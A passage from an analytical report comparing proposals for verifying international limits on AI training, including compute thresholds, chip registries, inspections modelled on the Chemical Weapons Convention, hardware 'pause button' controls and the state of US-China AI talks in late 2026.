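Their treaty would let people keep running existing models, because weights have already spread. They estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many of these will be public. The treaty would ban only large modifications, by limiting any further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP.

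That lower limit is harder to enforce than the main one. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP, so a group that stayed just within the cluster limit could reach 10²³ FLOP and break the rule on modifications in about ten weeks. It would need two years to break the main limit on training.

Even a perfect count of computation would not be enough, because better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Its authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they suggest that inspectors interview them and track where they work. Inspectors could then count researchers as they count chips, but they can't measure what a researcher knows or has told a colleague.

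Baker and colleagues address an easier detection problem, because their six layers of verification cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A single stolen copy of a model's weights on one server would fall outside the scheme. Inspectors check that declared work follows the rules and that no undeclared work is happening in known or hidden data centres. One example rule would require developers, before deploying a model widely, to test whether it makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain.

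Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. They also assume that training methods will improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may still have to govern.

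They prefer to check how models are created rather than how people use them. They compare this to controlling coal and steel instead of tanks, because agreements about the sources of power tend to be more stable than agreements about power itself. They rate rules for AI-enabled weapons as only slightly verifiable today, and expect them to remain hard to verify even after five years of serious effort, because such weapons are mobile and secret and inspectors cannot monitor them as they could a data centre.

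The fourth proposal would make some breaches physically impossible. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would stop training above a chosen amount of computation. It combines chip registries and export controls with hardware that would not exceed a limit or would need a licence to keep working.

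| Proposal | Smallest activity covered | Treatment of finished models | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Clusters above 16 H100s | People may run existing ones but not modify them heavily | Needs inspectors on site; remote monitoring may take two to five years to develop |
| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of chips for several months | Possible tests before wide deployment | Staff interviews and whistleblowing soon; technical layers need more research |
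| Harack and colleagues | Small data centres as well as large ones | Possible, but checking creation is preferred | Data-centre rules verifiable after about five years of serious effort |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a chosen limit | Hardware could restrict deployment | Several hardware controls not ready |

The main disagreement is about scale. Baker and colleagues leave out the clusters that are hardest to find, but if training methods keep improving, dangerous training may eventually be possible on clusters too small for their proposal to cover. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this with a very low limit and restrictions on research, both of which are much harder to verify. Neither approach gives much assurance about a single copy of a model that has already leaked.

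### The OPCW as a model for AI

Al Ramiah and colleagues name the Chemical Weapons Convention as one of their inspirations, along with nuclear safeguards and the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the convention's and cite its 97 declared production facilities as a precedent for making governments declare their sites. They warn that a precedent shows only that a rule is politically and practically feasible, not that it would work for AI.

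Some chemical rules would transfer well. Under the convention, a chemical site must be declared above one threshold and inspected above a higher one. The draft treaty similarly requires approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP and bans it above 10²⁴. It also counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until officials certify its destruction, so chips would be subtracted from the total only with physical proof.

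Inspecting at the OPCW's rate would be too slow. If 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in clusters of 100, there would be 2,000 such clusters. At the OPCW's 2024 rate of 200 industry inspections a year, visiting each cluster once would take ten years.

The draft's solution is to reduce the number of sites. Governments would have to move small clusters into declared facilities within 120 days, and consolidate further if inspectors still had too many places to watch. Chemical companies would find such consolidation difficult because they need their precursors at the factory, but the owner of a chip can keep using it over the internet after it has moved to another city, as cloud customers already do.

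The draft is also meant to avoid anything like the OPCW's delay in listing Novichoks. The head of the technical body could lower a FLOP limit immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

That council's voting rule is a weakness. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it would approve challenge inspections by consensus. As drafted, this seems to let either government block an inspection of itself. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. A veto would remove most of the value of challenge inspections, which are meant to reach places that a government would rather keep closed.

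The Pause Button goes beyond anything the OPCW does. Chemical inspectors check what a factory has made, but no OPCW device stops the equipment from making nerve agent. If chips reliably blocked forbidden runs, late detection would matter much less, because those runs would never finish. Harack and colleagues explain why such chips may be a long way off. New security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. A rival government also cannot check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so it would have to trust a supplier in the country it was verifying.

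### The case against verification

Sceptics are partly right when they say that AI is software, so inspectors have nothing to observe. Harack and colleagues accept that a state cannot reliably learn through spying alone what its rival's data centres are computing. They consider robust agreements on creating cyberweapons infeasible, because states can develop and stockpile such weapons in secret.

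One reply to sceptics is that AI, unlike most software, depends on specialised chips, and physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. This is convincing for a training run on tens of thousands of chips, which needs a large building and a great deal of power. It is much weaker for a finished model on one server, so the sceptics are mostly right about small-scale use.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two scholars of arms control, raise a more serious difficulty, which Daley summarises. They ask how easily an inspector can distinguish a weapon from its civilian counterpart, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian life. Missile silos are large, fixed and recognisable, so a rival can count them from outside. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspectors have to go inside the factory to find out, which can also expose trade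 secrets unrelated to weapons.

AI data centres are easy to see from outside, but the same chips may serve paying customers and an intelligence agency on the same day. To check a limit on training, an inspector may need to know how many chips there are, how they are connected and how busy they are. Daley points out that this information would also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A government might reject the inspections for that reason even if it intended to obey the limit.

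Engineers have proposed ways for inspectors to check compliance without revealing other information. In the scheme favoured by Harack and colleagues, a data centre would hand over only hashes of its work. A neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, would later check the full record and report only whether the work followed the rules. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computers where possible and inspecting military sites less intrusively.

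Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced the information that leaks from six small verification tasks, but he considers it conjecture that this would work for a whole inspection system against a hostile state. Lighter inspection of military sites might persuade generals to accept a treaty, but it would also give a cheat an obvious place to hide a training run.

Better analysis could make agreement harder. A rival's AI system might combine harmless-looking inspection records with satellite images and job advertisements to work out when a new model is due. Daley describes a cycle in which a government that fears this shares less data, its rival becomes more uncertain and demands more access, and that demand makes the government more fearful.

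Such disputes can stop an agreement, as they did in talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not results of measurement. The two governments had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

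A country could weaken the seismic signal of a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban treated this possibility as reason enough to reject one, although digging the cavity would have been difficult and might have left other evidence. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about a single hidden server. If they insist that inspectors must be able to find every running copy of a model, no agreement will meet that standard, however well inspectors can detect large training runs.

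Daley proposes testing the methods together before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for a complete nuclear test ban. AI is changing too quickly for a process that long, so he recommends short rounds of testing in which governments, companies and independent scientists measure what each method detects, what information it leaks and how soon it gives a warning. They could begin with unofficial exercises. Agreed error rates would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time an agreement came close, though governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

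Testing can't give governments a reason to cooperate. If one government believes that a lead in AI will give it a lasting and decisive advantage, it has little to gain from warning its rival. Daley concedes this and assumes for his example that both sides would rather not be surprised.

### Official steps in late 2026

The United States and China agreed in 2026 to continue talks on AI but have not announced any system for inspecting each other's chips or models. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel at their September summit in Washington, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Experts told VOA they expected the talks to produce a way for the two countries to notify each other about dangerous incidents, not comprehensive rules.

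Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other. No inspectors would check these reports, so in this respect the channel is closer to the voluntary exchanges under the Biological Weapons Convention than to declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

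The domestic foundations for an agreement between the United States and China are still weak. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the United States has no federal law specifically requiring AI companies to report safety incidents. They put the annual budget of the main federal body for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies but divides the oversight of AI among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

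The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

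The dispute over chips makes a shared account less likely for now. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the latest US restrictions on AI chips as a test of the improved relationship between the US and China. A chip register would require China to reveal the stock that those restrictions are meant to limit, including any smuggled chips. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.
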